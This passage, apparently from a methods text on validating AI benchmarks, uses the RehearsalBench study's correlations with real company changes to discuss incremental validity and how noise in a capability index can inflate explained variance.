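The first row alone makes the tests look equally useful. The formula describes the models used to fit the prediction. Adding a test can never worsen the fit to those models, but it can worsen predictions for unseen model families, so the third step is necessary.

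*RehearsalBench* (2026) carries out part of this procedure. It tests whether models can predict the effects of changes to a company, and compares twelve models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on 33 real changes. The researchers set most of their criteria before running the benchmark and marked those they added later. The two rankings correlated at 0.92, with a lower limit of 0.50. The correlation stayed at 0.73 or higher when they left out any one source of real changes, and at 0.90 or higher when they left out any one model. It was 0.83 without the changes that models recognised, so contamination probably does not explain most of the agreement.

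The evidence that the models differed on the real changes was weaker (p = 0.07), though it met the researchers' lenient limit of 0.2. A correlation of 0.92 with a real outcome also doesn't establish incremental validity by itself. If the models' order on both the benchmark and the outcome is nearly the same as their order by general capability, the benchmark may add nothing to a capability index.

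Noise in the capability index can also produce a gain in explained variance. If an outcome depends on capability alone and correlates with it at 0.8, an index with a reliability of 0.7 explains 45% of the variance in the outcome. Adding a second, equally reliable measure of capability with independent errors raises this to 53%. Researchers can check for this effect by adding an ordinary capability test to the index in place of the behavioural one and reporting both gains.
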